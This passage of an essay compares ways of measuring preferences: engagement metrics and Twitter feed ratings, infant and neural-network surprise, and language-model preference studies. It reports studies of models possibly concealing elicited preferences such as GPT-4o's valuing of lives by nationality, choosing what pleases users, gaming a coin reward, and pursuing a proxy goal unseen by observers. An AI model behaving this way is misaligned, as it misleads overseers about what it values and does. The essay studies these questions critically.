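| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Hold the user's interest for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

Both changes raise the average session from two videos to five, but one of them more than doubles the benefit and the other removes most of it. A company that sees only session length can't tell which change it has made.

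If the company keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.8, when the user watches six videos on average and gains nothing. Above 0.8, opening the app would leave her worse off, so she stops using it. The company sees a user who seemed to like the app more and more suddenly quit.

Moreish videos are sometimes good for the user. If each 0.1 increase in p also adds 0.2 to the value of a video, her benefit rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then starts to fall.

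Kleinberg and colleagues treat a person's considered preferences as the real ones. This assumes an answer to the question that the smoker's craving and regret left open. The assumption is sensible for someone who opens an app to check one message and looks up an hour later, but it fits less well when someone plans an evening of study, watches videos instead and is glad of the rest.

### Asking users what they want to see

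The obvious remedy is to ask people what they prefer, as Milli and colleagues did with 806 Twitter users in the United States, recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, keeping them hidden during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

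Participants rated tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed slightly higher overall than tweets from the time-ordered feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual spread in ratings). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the time-ordered feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. So, at least for political tweets, the feed that kept people on the site longer did not show them more of what they said they wanted.

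Anger may be part of the reason. Political tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (0.37). But across all tweets, Twitter's picks also left readers a little happier, so the ranking didn't simply select tweets that upset people.

For tweets in general, users rated those ranked by engagement slightly higher than those shown newest first, so these results support a narrower conclusion than "engagement doesn't measure what people want". The differences in ratings were also small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

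In a further, unplanned analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own political side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

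A company that asks users what they want doesn't have to assume that they want more of whatever they look at for a long time. Their answers can reveal that a user stared at a furious tweet but doesn't want more like it, which viewing time alone cannot. But the company has to trust the answers, as economists do when they ask people what they expect. Someone might say no to every tweet about a war because the tweets are distressing, and still want to know if the war spreads. Someone else might say yes to science news because they would like to be a person who reads it. Most users also rarely answer such questions.

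Users' answers also do not settle what a feed should contain. The researchers tried a version of the third feed that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. Users had rated the tied tweets equally, so the researchers relied on their own values when they favoured the less hostile ones.

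The small pool of tweets makes it hard to say what a real feed of this kind would look like. Ranking by engagement supplied about half the pool, and users might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them.

### Machines whose surprise can be calculated

Researchers who give machines the kind of test they give infants don't have to infer surprise from looking. If a neural network predicts the next frame of a video, they can calculate its error, the difference between the predicted frame and the actual one.

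In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues showed the same videos to 11-month-olds and three networks. Fifty-eight infants took part over Zoom, in 288 sessions. The videos showed simple shapes moving around a grid in six tasks. Two of the networks predicted the shape's next move, and the third predicted the next frame. All three had trained on thousands of simpler videos in which nothing unexpected happened. The researchers measured a network's surprise at an event by its largest prediction error on any frame.

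One task resembled Woodward's experiment with the reaching hand. Two objects stayed in roughly the same places while a shape moved to the same one eight times, and then the objects swapped positions. Infants looked longer when the shape went to the other object, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The networks made larger errors when the shape went to its usual object in the new place. The infants seemed to expect the shape to keep its goal, while the networks had learned to predict its path. These networks predate today's video models, so their failures are a poor guide to what machines can now predict.

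In another task, a shape that had always taken the shortest way round obstacles took a needless detour. Both infants and networks responded more to the detour than to an efficient route. The networks also predicted that a shape with a history of detours would keep making them. Infants gave mixed results on that task, but if anything looked longer when the detours continued.

A third task shows how much easier a network's error is to interpret than infants' looking time. In the earlier videos, a shape repeatedly fetched a key to remove a barrier around an object. In the test, the barrier no longer blocked the way, and the shape either went straight to the object or fetched the key anyway. The 48 infants as a group looked at both outcomes for about the same time. Stojnic and colleagues then analysed separately the 21 infants whose looking had fallen by half during the earlier videos. These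 infants looked longer when the shape fetched the useless key (7.14 seconds, compared with 5.25). The other 27 looked longer when it went straight to the object (10.00 seconds, compared with 8.83).

The researchers describe both groups as surprised, but by opposite events. The second group may have expected the shape to fetch the key as usual, or they may just have noticed a movement they hadn't seen before. Researchers studying a network don't have to ask whether surprise lengthens or shortens looking, because a larger error always means a worse prediction.

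The researchers still have to decide which errors to count. Averaging the error over all frames, instead of taking the largest, might have given more weight to a long, slightly odd movement than to a brief, very odd one. A network that predicts pixels may also make a larger error when a big patch of colour moves than when a small shape abandons its goal. A large error therefore doesn't show that the network was tracking goals.

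This method does separate surprise from liking, because nothing in the networks' training made one object better for them than the other. A low error is also no evidence of wanting, because a network doesn't need to want the shape to reach the red object to predict correctly that it will. Researchers need to give a machine choices to find out whether it has preferences.

### Asking language models to choose

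In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each pair, they asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and the model had to reply with only A or B.

The order of the options can affect the reply, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always replied A would then appear indifferent. But averaging can also hide a strong effect of order. Suppose a model picks the kayak every time when the kayak comes first and 20 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 60 per cent, the same as for a model that slightly prefers kayaks and is unaffected by order. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models were more decisive and answered more consistently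 across variations of the same question.

They then fitted a utility function to the answers. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a spread σ, and the chance of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ converts the gap between the averages, divided by the combined spread, into a probability. The probability is 50 per cent if the averages are equal and about 84 per cent if the gap is as large as the combined spread.

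Larger models fitted this formula better. They also seldom gave circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would do so in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. When researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

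Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Their evidence shows that the models' answers are consistent with one another. But a program that always picked the outcome whose description came first alphabetically would never make circular choices either, just as a shopper who follows a simple rule can pass Afriat's test.

The researchers' most striking finding was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated this rate by modelling the utility of saving N lives in each country as a × ln(N) + b. Because the curve is logarithmic, small differences in utility correspond to large differences in lives. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of b gives a rate of ten to one. A quirk of wording that shifted one curve by 0.7 would double or halve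 the rate.

The question about an "implied" state of the world also mixes preferences with expectations, because a model's answer depends on what it expects each outcome to lead to, just as the price Anna would pay for an umbrella depends on her forecast. The researchers find that larger models value a Democratic victory in 2028 at roughly the average of their utilities for the possible candidates, weighted by each one's chances. An agent with both beliefs and preferences should answer this way, but so could a model that had learned to write like a sensible person.

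### Four rooms full of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they liked with what they did. They first asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three wordings 100 times each. The answers depended a good deal on the wording. When the researchers invited Claude Opus 4 to talk about anything it liked, its most common keyword was "liminal", and "consciousness" was not in the top ten. When they asked what it would most like to talk about or work on, "consciousness" came up 74 times.

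They then let each model move between four virtual rooms, each with 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and another had letters that criticised and belittled it. The other two contained coding problems and repetitive tasks. The researchers shuffled the rooms each time so that a habit of starting with Room 1 would not be mistaken for a preference for its contents.

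In some sessions the models could explore freely. In others, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the critical room only 2, or entering the critical room earned 20 coins and the favourite room only 2. Each model had ten sessions of each kind. The table gives the average number of letters that two of them read from the favourite room and from the critical room:

| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Critical room pays most |
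|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |

The third model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, read only 26 per cent of its letters in the favourite room when it could explore freely, about the share expected by chance. When the critical room offered the largest reward, the model read more letters there than in any other room.

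Opus 4 seems to have a fairly stable preference that it weighs against money, while Sonnet 4 seems to have a stronger preference that gives way more easily. But some of the change in their behaviour may have come from false beliefs about the rules. The fee was for entering a room, so a model could pay 20 coins once and read all 20 letters. Sonnet 4 didn't understand this and sometimes paid repeatedly without reading anything. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty. An observer who assumed that both models understood the fees would mistake confusion for a change in what they wanted, as with the cat that hadn't noticed the lock.

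It is also unclear why a model would want coins. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend them. Yet Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins by going in and out of the critical room. It may have treated the payments as a sign of what the experimenters wanted. A trial run supports this. When the researchers mentioned that there were 80 letters in total, the model took it as an instruction to read them all.

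The researchers also gave these three models and an open-source one a 42-statement wellbeing questionnaire. They repeated it with irrelevant changes, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word. The answers generally changed, although some patterns stayed the same.

### A preference, an imitation or a guess about the user

Opus 4 may choose letters about consciousness because it has a stable preference for the subject. It may instead be continuing a familiar kind of text, since people have written a lot about machines that wonder whether they are conscious. Or it may have learned in training that such reflections impress users, and expect them to impress this user too.

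Tagliabue and Dung argue that if several independent measures agree across many conditions, they most likely measure the same thing. This argument is good when the measures can go wrong in different ways. A habit of staring, for example, wouldn't explain why an infant bangs a toy car after watching it pass through a wall. But a language model both names its favourite topic and picks a room by producing text. A learned habit of writing about consciousness would lead it to name that topic and also to enter the room with letters about it. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that their method assumes the models aren't choosing what pleases people.

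Training can also shape what a model says about itself. Most of the models the researchers tried for the questionnaire refused to answer 80 to 100 per cent of the time. They attribute this to training that discourages talk of feelings, and point out that if developers reward a model for denying that it has feelings, its denials are no evidence that it lacks them. Claims of suffering would be no better as evidence if developers had trained the model to make them.

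GPT-4o's exchange rate between lives is hard to explain as flattery, because few users would be pleased to hear it, and the researchers note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Imitation is a more plausible explanation. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models get larger, those from different companies rank outcomes more similarly, and they suspect this is because the models learn from much the same text. They see the agreement as a sign that the models acquire similar values, but we would also expect it if the models were all getting better at imitating the same writers.

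Varying the views that the user seems to hold could help to separate these explanations. If a model's choices changed with those views, they would probably be guesses at what the user wanted to hear. If the choices stayed the same, imitation and preference would both remain possible. A model that reliably imitates someone who values Japanese lives more highly would do as much harm as one that really values them more, but the difference matters for prediction, because an imitation may stop when the situation no longer resembles the text it came from.

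### What past behaviour says about new conditions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far an observer can predict an agent's choices in conditions where nobody has watched it. Their assumptions favour the observer. The agent always picks the action it expects to work best, and the observer knows the agent's goal. The agent also has correct beliefs about what each of its actions does in its training conditions. The observer sees the results of every action there, but can't see the agent's model of how the world works.

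In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose results also depend on the patient's blood pressure. In the two in five patients with healthy blood pressure, the new treatment always works and the old one works half the time. Across all patients, the new treatment works for 60 per cent and the old one for 40 per cent, so the AI chooses the new one.

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure healthy. Nobody has seen how the other three-fifths of patients respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is healthy. The new treatment could work for anywhere from 40 per cent of patients, if none of that group would recover, to 100 per cent, if all of them would. For the old treatment the range is 20 to 80 per cent. Because the ranges overlap, the AI could believe that either treatment is better, and both beliefs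 fit everything it has done so far.

Past behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice. Suppose that nine in ten patients already had healthy blood pressure and that the treatments worked as well for them as before. The new treatment would then work for at least 90 per cent of patients on the drug, and the old one for at most 55 per cent, so the AI would not choose the old one. In this example, the observer can be sure of that once more than two-thirds of patients already have healthy blood pressure. More generally, the AI is easier to predict when the new conditions occurred more often by chance in the old data. Watching it in several different environments can also narrow the possibilities.

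Bellot and colleagues prove that, whatever the past data look like, the observer can't rule out any choice if the AI learns only that something about its patients has changed, and not what. They also prove that behaviour can't show whether the AI sees its decisions as fair, meaning that it would expect the same result for a patient if that patient had belonged to a different group.

These are worst cases because they allow the AI to hold strange beliefs as long as they fit the data. A doctor would guess that patients who reach a healthy blood pressure with a drug respond much like those who have it naturally, and a well-trained AI may believe the same. An observer who can justify such an assumption about the AI's model of the world can predict much more.

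The observer's knowledge of the AI's goal matters even more. Suppose the AI learned to aim at its own idea of recovery instead of the test result its developers use. If the observer knows that this idea agrees with the test in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the test shows recovery, the observer can still put limits on how strongly the AI might favour either treatment, though looser ones than before. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, past behaviour puts no limit on what the AI will choose for patients on the drug.

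Language models that choose between A and B in a laboratory are a harder case than the medical AI, because researchers don't know what, if anything, the models are aiming at. Even if GPT-4o gave the same answer every time it was asked to choose between Japanese and American lives, researchers would still not know whom it would put first if it managed a hospital's waiting list.
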